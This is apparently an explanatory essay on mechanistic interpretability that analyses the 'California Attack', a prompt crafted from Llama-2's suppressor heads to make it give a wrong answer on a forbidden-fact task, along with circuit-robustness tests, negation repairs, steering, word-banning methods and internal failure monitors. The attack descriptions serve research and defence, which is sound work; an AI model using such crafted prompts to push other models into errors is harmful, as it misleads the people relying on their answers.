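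*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that different sets of connections can do the same job. It used an automatic method to extract 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models, varying only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits differed in structure, but those found on rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. Repeating the extraction on the same kind of words also produced different circuits. So if a second team ranked Llama-2's suppressors on other facts and got a different list, that alone would not show that the model suppresses those facts differently.

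*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that swapping a few equivalent examples can also change which circuit a method finds, and builds more stable circuits by repeating the search on random subsets of the examples. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that a circuit scored lower when the researchers replaced the components outside it with values from individual prompts than when they used averages. A test of the California Attack can address both problems with little extra work by ranking the suppressors on many random subsets of the facts, keeping the ones that reappear, and trying more than one kind of replacement.

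### An experiment on the Forbidden Facts prompts

Wang and colleagues' dataset already contains most of what a proper test needs. Each fact comes with three words to forbid: the right answer, a related wrong answer and an irrelevant word. For the mother tongue of Annick Alane, these are "French", "Tamil" and "leaf". A researcher could give each fact six prompts:

| Words added to the description of the assistant | Prompt forbids an irrelevant word | Prompt forbids nothing |
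|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Baseline without a ban |
| An unrelated place ("from Colorado") | Effect of any place name | The same, without a ban |
| The right answer ("from California") | The attack | Whether the attack needs a ban |

The researcher measures the share of facts on which the top answer changes from right to wrong, and the average fall in log-odds. The exact wording works only for answers that are places. For other answers, the researcher needs a sentence that accepts any noun, such as "an obedient assistant who often reads about tennis".

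A fact entered the dataset only if the model gave the right answer a probability above 50% under both harmless bans and forbidding that answer cut its odds at least a hundredfold. The second condition favours the attack, so researchers should drop it when estimating the success rate for ordinary facts.

The researcher should also split the facts by answer, choosing the heads and the wording on one group and measuring success on the other. If "French" appeared in both groups, the test would partly measure a quirk of that word. Finally, the researcher should repeat the measurement, with the wording unchanged, on a model not used to design the attack.

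The component explanation also predicts which facts are vulnerable. Before running an attack, a researcher can measure how much the suppressor heads attend to each answer when the prompt merely mentions it, and how much they suppress it. Attacks should succeed most often on the answers with the highest values. The comparison should include failed attacks, because Rana's attention signature looked convincing until he checked how often it occurred when the model followed the instruction.

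A second group of attacks should come from a search that uses no knowledge of the model's internals. The searcher tries many added phrases on the design facts and keeps the ones that cause the most errors, using the same number of model runs as the researcher who can see the heads. If this blind search does as well, knowing the components gave the attacker no advantage, though the explanation may still be right.

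### Rival explanations and their controls

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that would favour the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Any persona from a particular place disturbs the answer | Add "from Colorado" | About as many wrong answers |
| A Californian persona would name the city, not the state | Mention California in a sentence that isn't about the assistant | The attack stops working |
| The extra word makes it unclear what the prompt forbids | State that every word except "floor" is allowed | The attack stops working |
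| The answer format changes, as with "Sure thing!" | Compare the logits of "California" and "Nevada" | Both fall by about the same amount |

The Californian persona is the hardest of these to interpret for the bridge question, because a local might say "San Francisco" anyway. "From Colorado" doesn't rule out that explanation, so ruling it out requires moving the word away from the description of the assistant.

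"California" comes before the ban in the prompt, and Llama-2's heads can attend only to the current and earlier positions. The vector at "California" is therefore the same whatever the prompt forbids afterwards, so no earlier layer can have marked that word as forbidden. This rules out one version of the explanation that the ban is unclear. The ban can still affect later positions, including the end of the prompt, where the head forms its query.

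Removing the ban altogether is a weaker control than it looks, because if the attack then fails, either the ban may have caused the confusion or the suppressor heads may be less active without it. A sentence that allows every word except the banned one keeps the ban in place, so it distinguishes these explanations better.

"Sure thing!" should be counted separately in the results, because a stock opening phrase is poor evidence that a head suppressed one state. The 13B model could clearly produce the right answer, since it gave "California" a probability of 93.91% before the attack. Wang and colleagues' results on ordinary bans suggest what suppression should look like. If the model's top four answers without the ban are "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis", forbidding "Football" reliably produces "Tennis", because the suppressors lower the right answer and its near-copies together.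 An attack that works the same way should usually produce the next distinct answer. "San Francisco" fits this pattern, but "Sure thing!" probably doesn't.

### Named heads against random heads

To test the components, the researcher patches the named heads in every successful attack, then patches random sets of the same size. In Llama-2-7b-chat, these can be drawn from the 996 heads outside the suppression circuit. The random heads should come from the same layers as the named ones, and their outputs should change by a similar amount between the two prompts, since patching a head whose output hardly changes has little effect. If the named set restores more of the log-odds than each of 99 such random sets, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 100. The MLPs need the same comparison.

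L31H27 and L19H13 are especially useful controls. L31H27 ranks twelfth among the suppressors but gives the forbidden word only 0.04% of its attention on average. L19H13 is outside the circuit, yet it attends to the forbidden word more than L31H27 does and has a more suppressive OV circuit. If restoring L19H13 repaired the answers and restoring L31H27 did not, the general explanation could still be correct, but the list of responsible heads would be wrong.

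The experiment also needs a case where the right result is known in advance. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components, and checked that their method detected the difference. Here an ordinary ban on "California" can serve as that case, because patching the suppressor heads should weaken it. If patching doesn't weaken the ban, its failure to repair the attack would mean little.

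### A hypothetical success rate

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a researcher runs the attack on 200 held-out facts that the model answers correctly, and it changes the top answer on 62 of them. The success rate is 31%. Its standard error is

√(0.31 × 0.69 / 200) = 0.033

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 25% to 37%.

Some of those answers might have changed with any place name. Suppose "from Colorado" spoils 14 of the same 200 facts, including 10 that the attack also spoils. The attack alone then spoils 52 and the control alone spoils 4, a difference of 24 percentage points. Because both versions use the same facts, the standard error of the difference is

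√(52 + 4 − (52 − 4)² / 200) / 200 = 0.033

which gives an interval of about 17 to 31 points. This is the better measure of what the right answer adds.

Both intervals assume 200 independent trials. If the facts had only 40 different answers, each shared by five facts, and the attack always succeeded or failed on all five together, there would be only 40 independent trials. The interval around 31% would then run from 17% to 45%.

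### Results that would refute the explanation

A low success rate alone would not refute the explanation, but these results would count against it:

- "From Colorado" causes as many errors on the bridge question as "from California" does.
- Restoring the named heads repairs no more than restoring matched random heads, although the same patch does weaken an ordinary ban.
- In the attacks that work, the named heads hardly attend to the added word.
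- Inserting the named components' attacked outputs into the original run, all at once, leaves the log-odds of the right answer almost unchanged.

The last two need care. A head could respond to the added word indirectly, through information that an earlier layer had moved to another position. That would refute the claim that the head attends to the word and lowers it, but the head might still be a cause of the error. Later components may also compensate for inserted values, as they do in self-repair, so the researcher should measure both the effect on the final sum alone and the effect after later layers have reacted.

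### Testing the explanation on its worst cases

An explanation can be right on average but badly wrong on particular prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tests three published circuits for such failures. The method keeps each circuit's connections intact, replaces all the others with values from a different prompt, and compares the resulting output with the full model's by KL divergence. For each task, the paper combines 1,000 prompts with 1,000 sources of replacement values to make a million pairs.

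| Circuit | Average divergence | Worst divergence found |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Completing Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Naming a later year | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The worst case for the indirect-object circuit was an ordinary sentence in which Sean gives a basketball to Tiffany. The full model predicted "Tiffany", while the circuit predicted "them". The researchers noticed that many of the worst sentences mentioned a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. Six of the ten worst cases fit this explanation, but the other four involve the basketball. The circuit that handles years did much better, giving the same top answer as the full model even in its ten worst cases.

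This was a harsher test than the circuits' discoverers had used, because the replacement values could come from a sentence with a different place and object. The averages improved with more closely matched sentences, but the worst indirect-object case was still more than 15 standard deviations from the mean.

Wang and colleagues' 35 components have passed only tests based on averages. A worst-case test would compare the suppression they reproduce with the full model's suppression on each fact, then examine the largest gaps. The attack can be tested the same way. The most informative prompts are those where the answer stays wrong after the named components are restored, because something else must be causing those errors.

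A small random sample gives a limited guarantee. By uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's formula, 59 random prompts have a 95% chance of including at least one from the worst 5%. If a fixed attack on the 70B model failed on all 59 randomly chosen facts, the researcher could conclude with 95% confidence that it succeeds on fewer than about 5% of such facts. But an attacker searches for the rare prompt that works rather than choosing at random.

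*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes beyond sampling by proving that a circuit stays within a set distance of the full model for every input in a continuous region around given examples. But a guarantee about small shifts in a prompt's vectors would not cover an attack that adds words such as "from California", because the added words put new vectors between the existing ones.

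## Does knowing the components give control over the model?

Control over a model can mean predicting which inputs will make it fail, detecting a failure while it is in use, repairing the fault without damaging anything else, or guaranteeing that the failure can't happen again. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. Wang and colleagues restored "California" by patching seven components, but the patches used values from a run without the attack, which a company serving a model to the public doesn't have.

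The negation study by Yoon and colleagues is a good test case because they measured a failure, found components involved in it and then tried to repair it.

### Questions with "not" in them

The researchers built 105,048 pairs of prompts, each made up of a question, such as "What is the capital of India?", and the same question negated with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". The questions cover facts, logic puzzles and pictures. The researchers counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated version. Averaged over the benchmarks, the rate ranged from 37.4% for Google's Gemma 3-27B-IT to 71.1% for Meta's Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer 52.0% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 39.7%.

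When the models changed their answer, 87% to 98% of the new answers were still of the right type for the question, such as another city.

Some of the repetition may come from the odd wording. Few people ask "What is by no means the capital of India?", and a model might treat the extra words as a mistake. The researchers checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous but chose not to require them to sound natural.

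Models repeat an answer more often when they were more confident in it. They also give some answers to negated questions more often than others, and they are especially likely to fail when one of these common answers is the one they should avoid. For example, a model that often answers "Paris" does well on "What is not the capital of Spain?" but badly on the same question about France.

### What the components contribute

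Yoon and colleagues looked for the parts of Gemma 3-12B-IT that produce the new answer when negation works. They found heads that attend less to the old answer's cue words (such as "Spain"), MLP neurons that promote a rival answer, and heads that attend more to words such as "the capital of" and so support cities in general.

To test these components, the researchers ran the negated question but gave selected ones the values they have in the original question, which lacks "not". They measured how far this moved the model's preference between the new answer and the old one, where 0% means no change and 100% means the preference returned to its value in the original question.

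| Components restored | Shift towards the old answer | Same number of random components |
|---|---|---|
| One head, L31H13 (only what it draws from the answer's cue words) | 0.8% | – |
| Five heads | 21.4% | 2.1% |
| 256 MLP neurons | 24.7% | 0.1% |
| The five heads and 256 neurons | 35.2% | 2.2% |

The selected components clearly matter more than random ones. But restoring all of them leaves about two-thirds of the shift, and L31H13, the researchers' clearest example of weakened retrieval, has almost no effect alone. The contrast between selected and random heads is also weaker in the smaller Gemma 3-4B-IT, where five selected heads gave a shift of 29.5% and random heads gave 12.0%.

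A simpler method of control worked in one model but not at the same layer of another. In Gemma 3-12B-IT, adding "not" shifts the vector at the end of the prompt in a similar direction whatever the question. Subtracting the average shift at layer 24 restored the answer from before "not" was added in 41.8% of cases, compared with 4.6% without the edit. The same edit at layer 24 of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct raised the rate only from 19.6% to 19.7%. An earlier layer worked better in Llama, so an engineer would have to search for the right layer in each model.

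### Predicting which questions will fail

If negation works by weakening the heads that retrieve the old answer, negation should fail when those heads retrieve that answer most strongly.

Yoon and colleagues tested this on the version of each question without "not". They removed what the heads draw from the cue words and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. In Gemma 3-12B-IT, it fell by 0.084 nats on questions where negation later succeeded and by 0.047 nats where it failed. That difference is small enough to be chance, and it is the opposite of the expected direction. In Gemma 3-4B-IT, the drop was also larger for successes, at 1.187 nats compared with 0.276 for failures, and the difference was too large to be chance.

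The two patterns that do predict failure, confidence and the favourite answer, come from the models' answers alone. The strength of the relationship with confidence varies between models. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models changed their answer less often when it matched the favourite. Anyone who can query a model repeatedly can find its favourite answers without examining its attention heads.

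The California Attack is better evidence that researchers can predict failures from a model's components. Wang and colleagues found "California" by searching for words that attract a suppressor head, and the model did fail on the resulting prompt. But this is a prediction about one word, and nobody knows how many similar predictions would have been wrong.

### Detecting a failure in use

Internal signals look more useful once the model has read the question. In Gemma 3-12B-IT, "not" reduces attention head L31H13's attention to the cue words to 8.6% when negation succeeds, but only to 17.2% when it fails, from similar starting levels. The gap remains when the question is held fixed. On 150 questions where the model succeeded with some wordings of the negation and failed with others, the head's attention averaged 8.5% in the successes and 16.2% in the failures.

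An alarm could go off whenever this attention stays high. But the researchers report averages, and two groups with different averages can still overlap heavily. Judging the alarm would require knowing how many failures it catches and how often it goes off when there is no failure.

When failures are rare, a larger share of a monitor's alarms are false. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of failures and 10% of successes. If half of all answers are failures, 90% of its alarms are correct, but if 1% are failures, only about 8% are correct.

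In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting a concept in a passage, using 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a passage containing the concept above one without it (0.5 for random guessing).

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference between the average internal vectors with and without the concept | 0.942 |
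| Linear probe on the internal vectors | 0.940 |
| Asking another language model | 0.929 |
| Counting words | 0.914 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions, or features, chosen from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature stands for one concept. The autoencoder learns without labelled examples, which partly explains its low score here. When the researchers used their labelled passages to choose the feature, the AUROC rose to 0.917.

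Reading the model's internal state beats counting words by only 0.03. Language models wrote the passages, and their writing may contain telltale words that make counting unusually effective. The benchmark also tests whether a text contains a concept, which is easier than telling whether a model is about to make a mistake.

For many failures, checking the output is simpler than monitoring the model's components. A program can search the answer for a forbidden word. To catch a repeated answer, it can ask the question again without "not" and check whether the answer is the same. Internal monitoring is more useful when the output doesn't show what went wrong. "San Francisco" looks like any other wrong answer, but heavy attention from L27H29 to a word that the prompt doesn't forbid would be a specific warning. Wang and colleagues didn't test such a monitor.

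### Strengthening the parts that suppress

If negation fails because the suppression is too weak, strengthening it should help. Yoon and colleagues tried two edits on 606 cases in which Gemma 3-12B-IT repeated its answer. Removing what five heads draw from the cue words reduced repetition from 100% to 94.9%. Doubling the change that "not" causes in the 256 neurons reduced repetition to 58.6%. Both edits together reduced it to 57.6%, about 41 percentage points lower than the same edits to random components.

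The neurons account for nearly all of the effect, mainly by lowering the old answer's probability. In cases where negation already succeeded, doubling the neurons' change lowered the old answer's log-probability by 8.26 nats and the new answer's by 1.06. The neurons therefore suppress as well as promote, so the mechanism is less purely a withdrawal of support than it appears from the heads alone.

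The edit has several weaknesses as a repair. More than half of the failures remain. A failure counts as fixed if the old answer doesn't come back, even if the new answer is nonsense. The researchers don't report what the edit does to ordinary prompts. Doubling the change caused by "not" also requires running the question without "not" at the same time. Anyone who can do that already knows which answer to avoid and could reject it.

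The list of neurons may also need to differ by subject. When the researchers ranked neurons separately for each kind of question, the top 256 overlapped with the general list by only 21.5% on average.

### Training for larger corrections

Yoon and colleagues then changed the model's weights. Their method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), takes the change that "not" already makes to the logits and exaggerates it until another answer wins:

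target = z + β · (z_not − z), with β at least 1

Here z holds the untrained model's logits for the original question, and z_not holds its logits for the negated one. The gap m between the two highest logits in z measures confidence. The method picks the smallest β for which some other token beats the original answer by at least m, so a more confident answer needs a larger correction.

Suppose a model gives these logits when asked for the capital of Spain:

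| Token | Without "not" | With "not" | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 10 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Barcelona | 7 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Paris | 4 | 7 | 9.4 |

With "not", the model still answers "Madrid". The original gap m is 3, and β = 1.8 is just enough to put Paris 3 ahead of Madrid. Now suppose the model is more confident in Madrid, whose logit is 14 without "not" and 12 with it, while the other logits stay the same. Then m is 7, β rises to 3.4, and the target puts Paris 7 ahead of Madrid.

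The researchers capped β at 20. If amplifying the existing change can't give any rival the required lead, they leave the logits for the negated question unchanged. The method can therefore only strengthen a useful correction that is already present.

They trained Gemma 3-12B-IT on 14,951 pairs from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and penalised changes to its answers on questions without "not". For comparison, they trained the same model in three standard ways, with the same penalty. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give a specific alternative answer, taken from another question of the same kind. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the old answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the alternative relative to the old answer.

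| Training | Answer changed, PopQA | Answer changed, five other benchmarks | Right type of answer, other benchmarks | Answer diversity, other benchmarks | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% | 77.7% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95% | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% | 78.0% |
| Supervised | 96.8% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% | 77.0% |
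| DPO | 100% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% | 77.4% |

Diversity is the share of answers to a group of similar questions that differ from the group's most common answer. General ability is the average score on four tests, which cover knowledge, common sense, mathematics and instruction following.

ALiT best balances avoiding repetition with giving the right type of answer. Unlikelihood training and DPO stop the model from repeating itself, but nearly half of its new answers on the other benchmarks are the wrong type. With supervised fine-tuning, the model keeps the type right by learning a few stock replies. On PopQA its diversity fell to 8.0%, so about 92% of its answers in a typical group were the same.

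A stock reply fails exactly when it is the answer to avoid. On such questions, supervised fine-tuning reduced the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%, while ALiT reportedly raised it to 40.2%. On the remaining questions, ALiT reportedly raised the share to 67.1%. But ALiT's overall results are given as 85.0% and 96.6%, and an average over two groups can't be higher than both. Either some of the figures are wrong or they come from different sets of questions, so it is unclear how far ALiT overcomes the model's preference for its favourite answers.

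ALiT's side effects look small on the tests the researchers ran. It lowers general ability by 0.36 points, compared with 1.06 for supervised fine-tuning, 0.68 for DPO and 0.09 for unlikelihood training. None of the tests measures whether mentioning the right answer in passing makes the model less likely to give it, so we can't tell from them whether stronger suppression makes something like the California Attack easier.

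ALiT repairs the models successfully, but the list of heads and neurons contributed little to that success. The training adjusts attention and MLP layers throughout the model rather than targeting the components the researchers found. The analysis contributed the diagnosis that "not" has an effect even in failures, but that the effect is too weak. The models' outputs already suggested this, because repetition rises with confidence. Zhou and colleagues had also found that "not" nearly always moves the scores in the right direction, though often not far enough.

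The researchers also didn't compare ALiT with a version that requires the same margin for every question, so it's unclear whether matching the correction to the model's confidence helps or whether any sufficiently large correction would do. They tried the method on only one model, and it still repeats about 15% of its answers on the other benchmarks.

### Why deleting a suppressor head is a poor repair

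The most direct fix for the California Attack would be to delete the head that attends to the wrong word. Ablating the top suppressor head did bring "California" back, but deleting that head would also remove its useful functions.

Suppose the attack makes one head subtract 3 from California's logit and a second head subtract 1. If an engineer deletes the first head, "California" becomes a stronger prediction, so the second head subtracts 2 instead of 1. Total suppression falls by only 2, from 4 to 2, although the deleted head had been subtracting 3. If the same two heads enforce real bans, the deletion also makes the model worse at following them.

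McDougall and colleagues measured this kind of self-repair in GPT-2 Small, where deleting L10H7 would also make predictions on ordinary text worse overall. Nobody has published the same measurement for L27H29 in Llama-2. But L27H29 belongs to a group of heads that suppress forbidden words, so an engineer should expect deleting it to harm the model's performance until a test shows otherwise.

A narrower repair would leave the head's output alone and change what the head attends to, so that it ignores "California" unless the prompt forbids the word. That requires knowing the head's attention rule, the part of the mechanism Wang and colleagues understood least. The circuit's 27 other heads might also each attend more strongly to particular words.

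### Steering compared with instructions and fine-tuning

Engineers can also edit the residual stream while the model generates text, without changing the weights. This is called steering, and it usually means adding a vector that represents a concept. If researchers understand a model's internal vectors well, steering should let them control it precisely.

In the second half of AxBench, Wu and colleagues tested this by asking Gemma 2 models to follow ordinary instructions while also working a given concept into the reply. Another language model gave each reply three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a reply rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

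| Method | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoReFT, which learns edits to internal vectors | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which learns small additions to the weights | 0.615 |
| Steering with ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.543 |
| Steering with the difference between average vectors | 0.239 |
| Steering with a sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |
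| Steering with a linear probe | 0.098 |

The linear probe is nearly the best detector in this table but the worst steering method. A direction that detects a concept may have little influence on what the model writes, so a method's success at detection is not evidence that it can control the model.

Stronger steering doesn't solve the problem, because with every steering method it made the model follow the user's instruction less well. Prompting's lead over steering was also wider on the larger model. Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter one, while the best steering method's score fell slightly.

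Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders because many features had poor labels. They relabelled the features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their own posts. For example, a feature got the label "baseball" if it was active mainly on posts with that tag. Steering with the best-matched features still scored below prompting, but it came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several of the sites they used.

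The improvement is real, but the researchers measured it only on concepts that the autoencoder already represented well, because they kept the 50 best matches from each set. An engineer may need to control a concept that it represents poorly. The new labels were also simpler, and prompting improved with them too, so the new score can't be compared directly with the old LoRA score. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful for research than in a product.

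Both studies measure how well a method adds a concept. Keeping one out is a different task.

### Three ways to ban a word

In their Taboo experiment, Candussio and colleagues compared three ways to keep a model from using forbidden words. The first instructed the model to avoid them, and the second blocked their tokens during generation. The third used a sparse autoencoder to find the feature most active on each forbidden word, then pushed the residual stream away from the average of those features.

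The table gives the results for Gemma 3 4B. A description counts as valid if it avoids the word it describes (the target), the forbidden words and their related forms. For the last column, the same model read each description and tried to guess the target.

| Method | Valid descriptions | Used a forbidden word | Used only a related form | Target among the model's top ten guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
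| No ban | 34.0% | 52.1% | 12.3% | 24.7% |
| Instruction | 91.2% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 11.3% |
| Tokens blocked in advance | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Words checked during generation | 96.4% | 0% | 0% | 17.0% |
| Internal features edited | 55.7% | 31.4% | 11.9% | 21.1% |

Editing the features prevented fewer than half of the violations that occur without a ban. Even that may overstate how well the method works, because 45% of the edited descriptions in the human test drifted into another language, usually English, French or Spanish. A description in English is unlikely to contain a forbidden Italian word. About 6% of descriptions drifted with blocking, and none did with an instruction.

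The test somewhat disadvantages feature editing. The model received no list of forbidden words in that condition, so avoiding them depended entirely on the edit. The edit also averages the features, so on a card with five forbidden words, each feature contributes only a fifth of the total. The researchers didn't try combining an edit with an instruction.

Blocking beat the instruction for Gemma, but not for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b when it reasoned first. In that case, the instruction gave 97.4% valid descriptions, blocking in advance gave 92.3%, and checking during generation gave 87.1%. Both blocking methods kept out nearly all the forbidden words, but they scored lower mainly because the model named the target word more often, on 7.7% and 12.4% of cards respectively, compared with 2.1% under the instruction. The prompt never told the model to avoid the target word.

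Human players guessed the target from 38.1% of the blocked descriptions, 31.0% of the descriptions with edited features and 23.4% of those written under an instruction. The researchers suggest that blocking forces the model into more precise paraphrases, while an instruction makes it too cautious. Only eight people took part, so the ranking is uncertain. They guessed correctly 85% to 95% of the time when they used each other's descriptions.

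### What a blocked token guarantees

A program can block a token by setting its logit to minus infinity before softmax. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, the token's probability is then exactly zero, regardless of the prompt or what the model's components do. This works without any knowledge of those components.

In the three-word example near the start, California has a logit of 4, Nevada 2 and Oregon 1. Blocking "California" leaves Nevada with 73.1% of the probability and Oregon with 26.9%, so the model answers "Nevada". With a full vocabulary, it has other ways out:

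- "california" or "CALIFORNIA", which may be different tokens
- "Cal" followed by "ifornia", which spells the word in smaller pieces
- "the Golden State", which has none of the word's tokens but the same meaning

The guarantee covers only the blocked token. An engineer can extend it to other spellings by blocking more tokens, but this also blocks unrelated words. For each forbidden word, Candussio and colleagues blocked every token that begins with the word's stem or forms the beginning of that stem. One card forbids the Italian phrase "per la miseria", an exclamation of surprise. Because "per" and "la" are ordinary function words, the program blocked 2,171 tokens on that card, including pieces of "larghezza" (width) and the English word "permitting". The average was 469 tokens per card.

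The other version avoids this by checking each finished word against the forbidden list and going back if it matches. Gemma had no violations with this method. For gpt-oss-20b with reasoning, a forbidden word still appeared on 1.0% of cards and a related form on another 0.5%, so a guarantee that holds in principle also depends on the program that enforces it.

A list of spellings of "California" would not cover "the Golden State", and banning the meaning would require recognising every way of expressing it. Blocking also can only remove words. If a suppressor head has wrongly pushed "California" down, a program could restore the word only if it already had the correct answer.

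## Does the attack show that models can or cannot be understood?

Wang and colleagues tried to reverse-engineer how Llama-2 avoids a forbidden word, and stopped when they found that even its strongest suppressor heads follow faulty rules. They suggested that some behaviours of language models may have no simple explanation. But they had to understand something about those heads to design the California Attack, so the result can also count as a success.

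### The argument for pessimism

The researchers made the argument partly in the paper and partly in a post that they published alongside it. It has four steps:

1. Banning a word is a trivial task, which a simple program can do perfectly.
2. Llama-2 does it with about 35 components that behave differently from one another, and many of them follow faulty rules.
3. A faithful explanation of the behaviour has to cover its odd failures too, including the California Attack.
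4. So there may be no short, faithful explanation, and the behaviour may be computationally irreducible.

Wang and colleagues argue that if a model handles even a trivial task like avoiding a banned word in a complicated way, it may be extremely difficult to help people understand advanced systems or to guarantee how those systems behave.

The idea of computational irreducibility comes from Stephen Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002). A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to predict what it will do is to simulate it in full. The calendar is reducible, because you can find the weekday 10,000 days from now by dividing by 7 and counting forward by the remainder, 4, without going through the days in between. Wolfram's main examples of irreducible systems are cellular automata, rows of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. For some of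 these rules, he argues, there is no faster way to find the thousandth row than to compute the 999 before it.

The researchers call this part of their argument a conjecture. They accept that an irreducible system can have parts that are easy to predict, and they count their failure to find a California Attack on larger models as evidence against the conjecture. They say proving it would be about as hard as computing the behaviour's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces it, which no general method can compute. Finding a short program proves that a behaviour is simple, but failing to find one does little to show that it is complex.

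The argument, however, depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which is a different property from irreducibility. A cellular automaton's rule can fit on one line even if nobody can predict the result without running it. Looking up a number in a telephone directory takes seconds, but no short program reproduces the whole book. Llama-2 is more like the directory. It predicts a token in a fixed 32 layers, which a computer can easily simulate, but the researchers have no short description of what those layers do.

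### Is banning a word a simple task?

Llama-2 has to work out which token to block from an English sentence, and people can phrase a ban in many ways, whereas a programmer can specify the token directly. One reader of the post pointed out that the model had probably seen few prompts like those in the forbidden fact task. Its mechanism may have developed for a broader purpose, such as avoiding certain words in certain settings while still making sense. If so, some of the complexity may come from studying a general mechanism on a narrow task.

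Copy suppression explained seemingly separate behaviours of L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, and one general rule might similarly explain some of Llama-2's suppressor heads. Researchers could test this by checking whether heads that look different on the forbidden fact task do the same thing in ordinary text.

The number of components is also a poor measure of complexity. Thirty-five copies of one head would take hardly any longer to describe than a single head. One MLP, however, could contain many unrelated rules. One of the researchers acknowledged in the discussion of the post that their patching method doesn't show how interpretable each component is.

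### Arditi's objection

Andy Arditi, an interpretability researcher, disputed that odd failures imply irreducibility. In a comment on the post, he argued that the team had learned how the heads direct their attention, used this to design a prompt, and correctly predicted the result. This looked to him like the opposite of irreducibility. Knowing a rule that the model uses helps explain how it does the task, even if the rule is faulty.

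A simple program's faults can be as easy to explain as its successes. A calendar program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year wrongly gives 1900 and 2100 an extra day, and that one rule explains these errors as well as the years it gets right. An adversarial example is evidence of complexity only if it needs an explanation of its own. L27H29 lowers the score of what it attends to, and it tends to attend to "California". Those two facts explain both how the head can help enforce a ban on "California" and how it can do harm when the prompt forbids "floor".

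Arditi's comment relied partly on the researchers' early claim that the heads favour correct answers, which they later corrected. The correction weakens his objection but doesn't refute it, because the researchers still predicted the model's failure from what the heads do. But they couldn't explain why a head attends to "California", or identify another such word without searching again.

If each head attends most strongly to its own set of words for no discernible reason, a faithful explanation has to list them. The lists need not be very long, since 100 words for each of the 28 heads would make 2,800 entries, or about seven pages. A bigger problem is that attention also depends on the rest of the prompt, so the lists alone wouldn't predict when a head attends to one of its words.

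### Predicting some behaviour or all of it

One of the researchers replied that the answer depends on what "understanding" means. If it means predicting some non-trivial aspects of a model's behaviour, the researcher agreed with Arditi that the attack shows understanding is possible. But the researcher considered the attack evidence that models can't be understood in a stricter sense, which requires a description that fits into a 100-page paper and always predicts the most likely next token. The attack works on only some prompts, and the researcher doubted that 100 pages could hold the rule for which ones.

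The reply therefore accepts Arditi's point about partial understanding and defends the conjecture by setting a much higher standard. That standard is too strict to test whether suppression itself is complicated. To predict Llama-2's answer to every factual question, a description would have to include all the facts stored in the model, its mistakes, and the answers it gives when its first choice is banned. At 40 lines to a page, one line for each of the 2,634 prompts in the researchers' dataset would fill 66 pages. The full description would be too long even if the model's rule for suppressing banned words took a single sentence. A fairer test would supply the model's answers to the original prompts and require the description to predict only how they change when someone adds a ban or mentions the right answer.

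The attack's unreliability doesn't show that the mechanism is complicated either. In the original example, the answer changes only if the base-10 log-odds of "California" fall by more than about 1.4. If the fall varied between 1 and 2.1 on similar prompts, the attack would work on only some of them, even though the same heads were doing the same thing. Researchers would learn more by measuring the fall on each prompt than by counting wrong answers.

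They could then check how much each extra page of explanation improves accuracy. If one page about the suppressor heads accounted for 60% of the variation in the fall on new prompts, and ten pages accounted for 90%, the conjecture would look wrong for this behaviour. If ten pages accounted for only 65% and 100 pages for 70%, with most of the extra pages listing exceptions for particular words, the conjecture would look much more plausible. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for Llama-2.

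Arditi's standard has the opposite weakness, because a researcher can meet it while leaving most of the mechanism unexplained. Half of the attack's effect disappears only when researchers restore four MLPs, and nobody has explained what those MLPs do. A researcher can build an attack from one correct prediction, but a guarantee about the model's behaviour has to hold for every prompt it covers.

### Would a stronger model be simpler?

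Wang and colleagues give two reasons why their pessimistic conclusion might not follow. The first is that Llama-2 may not be very capable, and stronger models could have simpler mechanisms. They cite the California Attack as evidence for this, since a more capable model might not make such a silly mistake, but they also cite it as evidence that the mechanism is inherently complicated. The attack fits both explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

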